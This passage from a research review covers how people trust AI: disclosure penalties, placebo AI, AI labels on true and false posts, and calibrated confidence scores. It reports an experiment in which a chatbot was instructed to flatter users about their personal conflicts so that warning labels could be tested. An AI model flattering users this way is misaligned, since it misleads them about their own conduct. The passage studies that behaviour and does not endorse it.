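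*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the alternative about 56% of the time. The effect varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. The experiments span two decades, so many concern systems much weaker than today's.

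These reviews explain which option people prefer, but not whether that preference is justified. People who prefer a human because they believe an AI is less capable undertrust the AI if they are wrong, but their trust may be well calibrated if they are right.

### When rejection is rational

A user may reject a system's advice because they have information it lacks. Irlenbusch's survey describes a study of loan applications in which people improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the applicant. But in another study in the survey, managers overrode an algorithm's recommendations to pursue their own goals, and predictions became less accurate.

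Checking an alert also takes time, and the benefit may not justify it. If p is the chance that an alert is true, B is the benefit of catching a real problem and C is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when:

p × B > C

In the drilling experiment, students earned 3 points for each second they kept drilling and 100 for catching a full cart. If checking an alarm took two seconds, they lost 6 points of drilling, so checking was worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than a 6% chance of being right. Answering nearly every alarm was therefore sensible and didn't show that students trusted the alarm too much. The same calculation can favour ignoring alerts. If only 2% of a hospital monitor's alerts are true and each takes three minutes to check, staff spend two and a half hours for every real problem they find, which is worthwhile if the problem is a cardiac arrest but probably not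 if it is a loose sensor.

A system that works well on average may work badly for a particular group. Suppose it is right 92% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 72% of the time for the rest, which gives an overall accuracy of 90%. Someone in the smaller group who is right 80% of the time without help would lose 8 percentage points of accuracy by always following it. Their refusal to use it would look like undertrust to anyone who knew only the overall figure. Most users can't check how accurate a system is for people like them, so they may also suspect a weakness that doesn't exist.

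People who are held responsible for a decision can have good reason to reject a system's advice, even when doing so makes decisions worse. Irlenbusch cites research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If an employer blames staff for following a wrong recommendation but not for ignoring a correct one, staff may protect themselves by ignoring recommendations. People may also object to letting a machine make certain decisions at all, however accurate it is.

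A low usage rate alone is not evidence of undertrust. Suppose staff at two clinics each act on 30 of every 100 alerts. In the first clinic, only 30 alerts are true, and staff act on exactly those. In the second, 90 are true, so staff ignore at least 60 real problems. The usage rate is the same in both, so finding the clinic with the problem requires checking what happened after the ignored alerts.

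## Does learning that AI is in control make people rely on it less or more?

People sometimes know little about a system except that it uses AI. They tend to rate a story lower when they think AI wrote it, and to trust a colleague less for admitting to using AI. Yet people who believe that AI is helping them often expect to do better, even when the supposed AI does nothing. There is less evidence on whether knowing that AI is involved changes how much people rely on a system, and much of it shows no change.

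### Changing only the label

To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers show everyone the same output and vary only what they say about its source. For example, they might tell some participants that ChatGPT wrote a poem and tell others that a poet wrote it. They assign these labels at random, so if the two groups' ratings differ by too much to be due to chance, the label must have caused the difference.

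Comparing real AI work with real human work would mix the effect of the label with differences in quality. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, but by a smaller margin when the use of AI was disclosed. A lower rating for work labelled as AI-made therefore doesn't mean that people prefer what humans make.

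The result also depends on what the comparison group is told. Disclosure replaces silence, so measuring its effect means comparing people who learn that AI was involved with people who learn nothing. Many experiments instead compare an AI label with a human one. An essay from the University of Michigan describes two experiments that included both comparisons. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email. Some learned that AI had written them, some that a human had, some that it could be either, and some learned nothing about the author. There was a clear penalty when people knew that AI was the author, but most of those who learned nothing never considered that it might be. For messages like these, saying nothing may have much the same effect as claiming a human author.

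Because the output is identical, two groups who rate its quality differently can't both be right, although the experiment doesn't show which group is wrong. However, it can be reasonable to trust a colleague less for having AI write an apology, even though the words are the same, because whether they wrote it personally is a fact about them.

Studies of disclosure often mix three outcomes:

| Outcome | Example |
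|---|---|
| Trust in the system | How well someone expects the software to do the job |
| Trust in a person who uses AI | How far someone trusts a colleague who wrote a report with it |
| Reliance | Whether someone takes the software's advice or leaves it in control |

An AI label can change some of people's attitudes or behavior without changing others. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice. Akpinar and colleagues cite another experiment in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with either label, but thought its creator was less qualified if the creator had used AI.

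### People who admit using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people. It reports thirteen experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included writing messages, analysis and art, and those disclosing their AI use included supervisors, professors and investment funds. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who did not, and in three cases trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20%. In one experiment, which Glessmer (2025) describes on a teaching blog, students trusted a teacher who admitted grading a test with AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant or one who said nothing.

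Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it lowers legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. People expect a professor or manager to use their own judgment, and they learn from the disclosure that this may not have happened. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the researchers divide legitimacy into three parts. If a manager uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, for example, colleagues may feel that this is not how hiring normally works (typicality), that the manager is avoiding effort (commitment) and that the shortlist doesn't reflect the manager's own judgment (authenticity). An experiment and a replication supported a sequence in which disclosure lowers typicality, then commitment, then authenticity and then trust. The researchers varied only the disclosure, so the experiments are stronger evidence that disclosure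 lowers trust than that the steps occur in this order.

Doubts about the quality of AI can't fully explain the penalty. Glessmer quotes a finding from the 2025 paper that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone. People who used AI themselves also condemned others for using it. Patients could therefore trust a doctor less after such a disclosure without distrusting the software.

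### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports sixteen experiments on how people judge the work itself. Most of the 27,491 participants read stories or poems generated by ChatGPT. They were told that the text was written by AI, by a person or, in some cases, by a person using AI. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

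This average is small, and some of the individual experiments found no clear effect on some ratings. But the penalty also appeared in the last experiment, in which 1,572 people read winning stories from a writing competition, all written entirely by humans. They rated a story's appeal about 0.39 points lower if they thought AI had written it, and lower by almost exactly the same amount if they thought a person had written it with AI.

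The researchers also tried to remove the penalty by having people read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, giving the AI a name and a gender, and describing it as a tool. None of these worked reliably. Making the AI seem more human increased the penalty in one experiment, but two follow-ups did not confirm this (*Online Appendix*).

Raj and colleagues think people rate writing lower when it is labeled as AI-written because they see it as less authentic. In every experiment that measured perceived authenticity, the penalty was no longer measurable once they accounted for those authenticity ratings. This fits their explanation, but a reader who dislikes a story because of its label may also rate it as less authentic, so both ratings could fall without one causing the other. Many readers also want authenticity in a story, while it may matter much less to someone choosing a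 hearing aid.

### What an average can predict

The consumer meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* covers many more kinds of AI. It combined 440 results and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), where negative numbers mean that people respond less favourably to AI than to the alternative. The average across all settings is therefore very likely to be negative.

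Someone planning a particular product needs the prediction interval instead, which shows where the effect in one new setting would probably fall. It runs from about −1.20 to 0.78:

Prediction interval = average ± 1.97 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE, the uncertainty about the average, is about 0.04. τ, which measures how much the true effects differ between settings, is about 0.50, so it accounts for almost all of the interval's width. More studies would reduce SE, but even if SE were zero, the interval would still run from about −1.2 to 0.8.

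At the lower end of the interval, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the alternative about 80% of the time. At the upper end, the figure would be 29%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer AI in about a third of settings. The maker of a new device could therefore expect some aversion at odds of about two to one, but could not tell from the average how strong it would be. The interval describes the average response in a new setting, and individual responses will vary around that average.

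### When a sham AI raises expectations

A placebo can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers apply the same idea to AI by telling people that a system is helping them when it does nothing. These experiments are unusually informative about calibration because the system itself provides no benefit. People who expect it to help are therefore overtrusting it, unless the expectation itself improves their performance.

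In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. People who believed that an AI was adapting the task to them expected to do better, and afterwards still thought the AI had helped. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but they may have expected more because they were good at puzzles.

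In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) looked at whether such beliefs make people take risks. They analysed data from 27 people who played a card game while wearing a cap that recorded brain activity. They told players that an AI system was using these signals to adjust inaudible sounds, which would help them follow the cards as they were shuffled. There were no sounds, and the cards moved too fast for anyone to follow. Players still expected to score an average of 480 points with the system supposedly on and 347 with it off, a difference of 39%. Their belief in the system did not measurably weaken after they had used it.

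Players could win points by turning over more cards, but they risked hitting one that lost them many. On average, they did not turn over measurably more cards when they thought the device was on. Only those who expected a larger gain from it took more risks, so the paper's subtitle, that anticipating augmentation "increases risk-taking behavior", is broader than its result. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so another trait of the more hopeful players might explain the difference. The study had only 27 players, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone applies it to people who drive or set drug doses.

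Later experiments have replicated the rise in expectations more consistently than any change in behaviour. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 64 people on identifying letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Some first read that the AI was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. Others read that it was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress.

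Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it. In an online replication with 95 people, negative descriptions of the AI again did not lower expectations. People seemed to gather information faster when they thought the AI was on, according to a model of their response times and errors.

Von Felten and colleagues found no such benefit in 2026 with a computer mouse. Their 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary mouse, which was described as having no support, AI that corrected the cursor's path, or AI that also used signals from a wrist sensor. To make the descriptions convincing, the researchers staged a connection error and asked students to take off their watches. Students expected to do better with either AI, but their speed, accuracy, workload and usability ratings did not measurably differ. The study could detect only medium or large effects. The question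 about expectations also asked students to compare the versions, which may have encouraged them to predict a difference.

Descriptions can also change how people see a system's motives. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* reports an experiment in which all participants used the same mental health chatbot, built on GPT-3, an early language model. Some heard that the chatbot was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Those who expected it to be caring found it more trustworthy and effective, and their conversations became more positive. Only 24% of those who heard that it was manipulative thought it was malicious. Like the letter experiment, this suggests that warnings may lower trust less than praise raises it. Axios does not give the number of participants, and people may respond differently to today's far more capable chatbots.

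### What decides the direction

The penalties and the placebo effects contradict each other less than they seem to, because the writing experiments compared AI with a human author, while the sham experiments compared it with no help at all. Someone can think that AI is worse than a human expert but still better than no help.

The consumer meta-analysis shows how much the alternative matters, along with how much control the AI has and what researchers call it:

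| Type of study | Average effect |
|---|---|
| AI compared with an expert | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a non-expert | 0.01 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI described as a robot | −0.83 |
| AI described as a system | −0.17 |

The figures on autonomy are the most relevant to how people react when they learn that AI is in control. They suggest that people object more to AI with extensive autonomy than to AI with a limited role. But these rows compare different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks and participants, and the figure for robots comes from only 13 results.

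Reliance also depends on the task. People readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, but they may want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate (MIT Sloan, 2025). Another meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and found that acceptance also varies with the AI's capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise and how human it seems.

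Von Felten and colleagues cite research by Langer and colleagues in which people thought the same system was more complex and competent when its label was "AI" rather than "computer". In some settings, however, the "AI" label also lowered trust and made the system seem less fair. The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 readers saw news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use or a detailed account. Not every disclosure lowered their trust. About two-thirds preferred detailed disclosures, but the study describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the news.

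People's existing attitudes change the size of the effect more clearly than its direction. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still penalised disclosure, but less than others did. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who knew AI tools well and those who did not.

### From ratings to behaviour

A lower rating doesn't always lead to a different choice. In one of the creative-writing experiments, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label had no measurable effect on how many did. This was a weak test, because the label alone did not clearly make the text less appealing in that experiment.

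In a weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues that changed only the label on an estimate, people relied more on the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm. Leffrang and Mueller found no change in advice-taking, and Villa and colleagues found no average change in risk-taking. None of these results suggests that people generally rely less on a system once they learn it uses AI.

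The consumer meta-analysis suggests some aversion in behaviour, but it has little evidence from realistic choices. Only 52 of its 440 results came from studies that gave people a real stake in their answers. The average effect was −0.16 in those studies and −0.22 in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 21 results came from the field, and their average effect of −0.25 was no closer to zero.

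Most of these experiments also involve a single decision about an unfamiliar system. Someone who wears an insulin pump for a year will see it work thousands of times, and the label may matter less as that experience builds up.

### Is the penalty shrinking?

Aversion to AI systems seems to have weakened. In the consumer meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. In the newer studies, people's beliefs about AI were no longer negative on average (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) still were. Some of the remaining aversion may therefore have little to do with how capable people think AI is.

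Newer studies may also have used different tasks, which could explain part of the change. The latest studies were published in 2023, which means few can have tested people who used chatbots every day.

The other penalties show less sign of declining. The creative-writing penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, though 15 months is a short time to look for a trend. Schilke and Reimann's April 2026 follow-up still found that people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use. In an essay for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether this penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and reliable.

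Their theory implies that wider use of AI won't end the penalty by itself. If people penalise AI use because it seems improper for the role, the penalty should fade when they come to see it as a normal part of the job. The theory would also explain why people who use AI still condemn others for it, since private use doesn't change what they think a professor or manager ought to do. Repeating one of these experiments every year, with the same design and similar participants, would show whether the norm is shifting.

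### Admitting AI use or being found out

Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory and however they worded it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed their AI use.

These findings create an incentive to hide AI use. Let D be the trust someone loses by disclosing it, E the larger amount they lose if others expose it, and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs them less trust on average whenever:

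p < D ÷ E

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people with less than a 50% chance of being exposed lose less trust on average by staying silent. This calculation includes only the discloser's reputation and leaves out what the audience has a right to know.

Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, reports an experiment with 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they did not think less of the institution behind it. People who learned about the AI only afterwards thought the source was much less trustworthy and transparent. They had not suspected AI because the message was of professional quality.

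Suspecting that AI was used can affect people's judgments even without disclosure or exposure. Akpinar and colleagues had 69 people with expertise in machine learning judge research abstracts, and asked some of them to guess how much AI had been used. Those asked could not reliably tell, but their guesses still influenced their ratings. A writer who never used AI can therefore face part of the penalty if readers wrongly think they did.

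## Does disclosure help people judge when to rely on AI?

A label that changes people's trust by the same amount for every output can't help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it moves the criterion, c, but leaves the sensitivity, d′, unchanged.

Reader B in the earlier X-ray example accepted 60% of the AI's helpful suggestions and 20% of its harmful ones, and was right in 80% of all cases. Suppose an "AI-generated" label makes B warier of every suggestion and raises c by 0.5. B would then accept only 40% of the helpful suggestions and 9% of the harmful ones, and accuracy would fall to 77%. If the label instead reassured B and lowered c by 0.5, accuracy would rise to 82%. B's d′ would stay at 1.09 in both cases.

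A uniform label can therefore help if average trust is too high or too low and the label moves it in the right direction. More wariness would lower reader A's accuracy from 80% to about 79%, even though A accepted 80% of the harmful suggestions, because the AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements and A can barely tell which ones.

A label could also help by prompting people to check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from chatbots, distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Doubt alone affects good and bad answers alike, while a successful check gives people evidence about that particular answer.

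### Labels on true and false posts

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of text on average in a representative British sample. To learn whether labels help people tell true content from false, researchers have to label both kinds and compare the effects.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how labels on AI-generated images affect whether people believe the claims posted with them. The study used 1,354 participants and 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set of posts were true. One group of participants saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-generated image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Participants said whether they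 believed each claim.

Participants' d′ for telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small difference that is only just distinguishable from chance. They rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% against 82.1%). But participants in the groups with labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with human-made images. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. If the labels had prompted them to check claims, they should have become better at judging true claims as well as false ones.

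In this experiment, whether an image was AI-generated was unrelated to whether the claim was true. The same shortcut of doubting claims that come with AI images would work better on a platform where most of those claims were false, but it would still help anyone who spreads falsehoods with ordinary photographs. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that unlabelled items gain credibility when others carry warnings, even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

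In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) report a science communication experiment in which 433 people in China saw eight posts about food and disease written by GPT-4. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice that it had been detected as AI-generated, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings relative to those of labelled true posts, calculated from their regression.

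| | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

People rated true posts as clearly more credible than false ones when the posts had no AI label, but rated the two about equally when they were labelled. Lin and Zhang suggest, though they did not test this, that readers see machines as objective but cold. The first belief would make false posts that look factual more credible, and the second would make the explanations in true posts less credible. The label lowered ratings of true posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI, and on one of the two topics it also raised their ratings of false posts less.

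The result needs repeating with more than eight posts. Lin and Zhang also chose false posts that a pilot group rated between 1.5 and 2.5, which left the ratings more room to rise than to fall. Labels made false content more believable in one experiment and less believable in the other, but in both, people became worse at telling true from false.

### Labels on financial advice

A label might still make people read more closely. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote the same advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and a member of an online forum. They showed 285 American adults the advice with a correct label, a wrong label or no label.

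Even without labels, participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten ratings, and correct labels added little to this preference. Under an AI label, they rated the planner's style as more readable (by 0.49 standard deviations) and less likely to mislead (by 0.47). Under an expert label, they distinguished the styles mainly by readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to scrutinize text with an AI label and to defer to text with an expert label.

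The evidence for this is weak. The comparison was only descriptive, and the readability gap between the planner's and the AI's styles was slightly larger under the expert label, at 0.57. All three styles also contained the same facts, figures and recommendation, so noticing the differences did not help people choose better advice. People reported what they would do rather than making real financial decisions.

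Wrong labels had clearer effects. People rated AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher on both quality and fit to the situation when it carried a human label. The planner's advantage in fit also shrank.

### Warnings about errors and flattery

A warning can describe a fault rather than just name the source. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that flatter their users. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

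One group of participants saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being. The table shows how much each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| | AI label only | Flattery warning | Warning with harms |
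|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No measurable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | No measurable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but no banner measurably changed how they saw the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also have assumed the warnings applied to others.

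The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much, 0.08 or 0.09. The true effect on that belief could plausibly be as large as 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth finding. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

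General warnings about mistakes have done little better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how closely medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study they review, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. In a third, 400 people received a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at relying on the AI appropriately, and some became more confident after relying on it badly.

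### Overall accuracy and known weaknesses

Stating how often a system is right gives people a figure to match their trust to. Earlier studies cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that this information can increase reliance. But a single figure for the whole system, like a uniform label, is the same for every output, so although it can correct average trust, it can't help people decide which answers to doubt.

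People may not make full use of an AI's stated accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI performed as stated, following it every time would have raised their accuracy by 39 percentage points, but they gained only about a third of that. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. The study's statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants, and the AI may have done worse than usual on these questions.

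Notes on where a system fails can in principle help people more, because they show which outputs are more likely to be wrong. In the X-ray example, a reader who knew that the AI did well on sharp images but badly on blurred ones could reach 85% accuracy instead of 80%.

Blanchard and colleagues see promise in notes that describe an AI's typical failures, but the evidence they cite is limited and comes mainly from a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. In that study, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Sources can also help, because they make an answer easier to check. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

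### What a calibrated confidence score means

A confidence score is more specific, because the system attaches one to each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If it rains on only 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, the forecasts are overconfident. Calibration here compares a system's stated confidence with its performance, whereas calibrated trust concerns what a person expects of the system.

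Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error:

Expected calibration error = sum over all scores of (share of answers with that score × gap between the score and the accuracy of those answers)

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones. Its user can't tell the two kinds apart, is right 70% of the time on both, and follows the AI only when its score is above 70%. The table compares three ways of scoring the same answers.

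| Type of score | Easy questions | Hard questions | Calibration error | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for all | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Separate and calibrated | 90% | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| Separate and overconfident | 99% | 80% | 19.5 points | 70% |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 140 of 200 questions, but its score is useless for deciding when to follow its answers because it lacks what Lee and See call resolution. The overconfident system separates easy questions from hard ones, but a user who takes its scores at face value will follow it every time. If the user learned that a score of "80%" meant a 50% chance of being right, they would do as well as with the calibrated scores.

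### Do calibrated scores lead to better decisions?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest comparison in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence varied by group: 60%, 70% or 80%.

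| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Decisions improved most when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy. Trust ratings did not measurably differ between the groups, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. Only 29% of people who used the underconfident AI and 26% of those who used the overconfident one noticed the mismatch.

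In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people feedback after each practice task and told them whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions did not measurably improve. People misused the overconfident AI less but rejected more of its correct advice. Their trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although it was still right 70% of the time. They seem to have taken the warning about its confidence scores to mean that its answers were also unreliable.

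*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit but defines calibration differently. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's answers with high, medium or low confidence. The researchers counted a case as calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points in those cases and by 2 points when those pairings were reversed.

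This definition counts a system that is 90% confident and right nine times out of ten as miscalibrated on the tenth. The comparison is therefore closer to helpful hints versus misleading ones. Every participant also saw both kinds from the same AI, whose scores were high when it was right or low when it was wrong in 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weak evidence of how much they would benefit from calibrated scores.

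People judged the AI's usefulness more by how confident it seemed than by whether its confidence was justified. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated its usefulness at 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when its confidence was low. The ratings differed less between calibrated cases (2.21) and miscalibrated cases (2.09).

A third study found no benefit from calibration alone. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people rain forecasts and 175 people predictions about whether borrowers would repay loans. Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But it did not change people's trust ratings or how closely their willingness to cancel an outing or approve a loan followed the predictions.

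Nizri and colleagues measured this closeness as a correlation, which can miss much of what calibration changes. If every forecast is 10 points too high, people may cancel too many outings even though their choices still correlate with the forecasts. The study did not measure whether people's decisions were correct, so its results don't contradict those of the photograph experiment.

### Do people ignore the numbers?

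People may pay little attention to confidence scores. In the quiz tournaments described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that an agent's confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence scores had little effect on trust, while a model's stated and observed accuracy had a larger effect.

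But in the photograph experiment, people adopted much more of the advice when the stated confidence was higher, although their trust ratings hardly differed. The problem was that they used the confidence numbers without questioning their accuracy.

The format can change how people use a score. Nizri and colleagues drew on prospect theory, a theory of how people make choices under risk, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. It describes the perceived probability, w, of a stated probability, p, as:

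w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore made the calibrated scores more extreme, so that people would perceive roughly the intended probability. People's actions then followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone, for both rain and loans, but their trust ratings again did not change. People may simply find more extreme numbers easier to react to, and it is unknown whether their decisions were better. A maker who did this would also be showing people scores that no longer matched the system's accuracy.

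Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people's estimates of a language model's accuracy came closer to its actual accuracy when the wording of its explanations reflected its internal confidence.

Practice with feedback can teach people to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour was more common and its confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The two colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help.

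| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a version of the updating rule described earlier, in which people revise both their general trust in the AI and how much weight they give its confidence score. By their model's average values, people at first treated a stated confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, they treated it as about a 32% chance, which was still too high because the AI was almost always wrong when it gave that score.

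The reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them never got far above chance. The other three groups had unusually good conditions, since the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants also had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's. In the second photograph experiment, participants did have their own judgment, and feedback and a warning about the scores produced no measurable gain.

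## How do patients respond to AI in their care and in the devices they wear?

Most patients don't get the confidence scores or feedback that helped people in those experiments. They may hear only that their doctor uses AI, or that a watch contains it. A disclosure can affect their trust in the software, the doctor and the resulting decision differently. Most of the studies asked members of the public to imagine a consultation or a device, so they measure attitudes and intentions more than reliance.

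### Doctors who say they use AI

For *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (2025), Chen and Cui asked 1,762 American adults in June 2024 to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering seeing "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI, and one read that the doctor didn't use it. The other two read that the doctor used AI, "such as ChatGPT", either moderately or extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments.

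| What people read about the doctor | Intention to seek help (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Doesn't use AI | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

People also trusted the doctor less, as a person and as a professional, when the doctor used AI. How much AI the doctor used made little difference compared with whether the description mentioned it at all.

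The size of the penalty depends on the comparison. Compared with saying nothing about AI, stating that the doctor doesn't use it raised people's intention to see the doctor by 0.13, almost as much as disclosing moderate use lowered it. Some people who were told nothing may have suspected that the doctor used AI, or those told that the doctor doesn't use AI may have taken this as a sign of a careful doctor. Chen and Cui's main analysis combined these two groups, and intention was about 0.25 lower in the two groups told that the doctor uses AI. Compared with only the group told nothing, it was about 0.18 lower.

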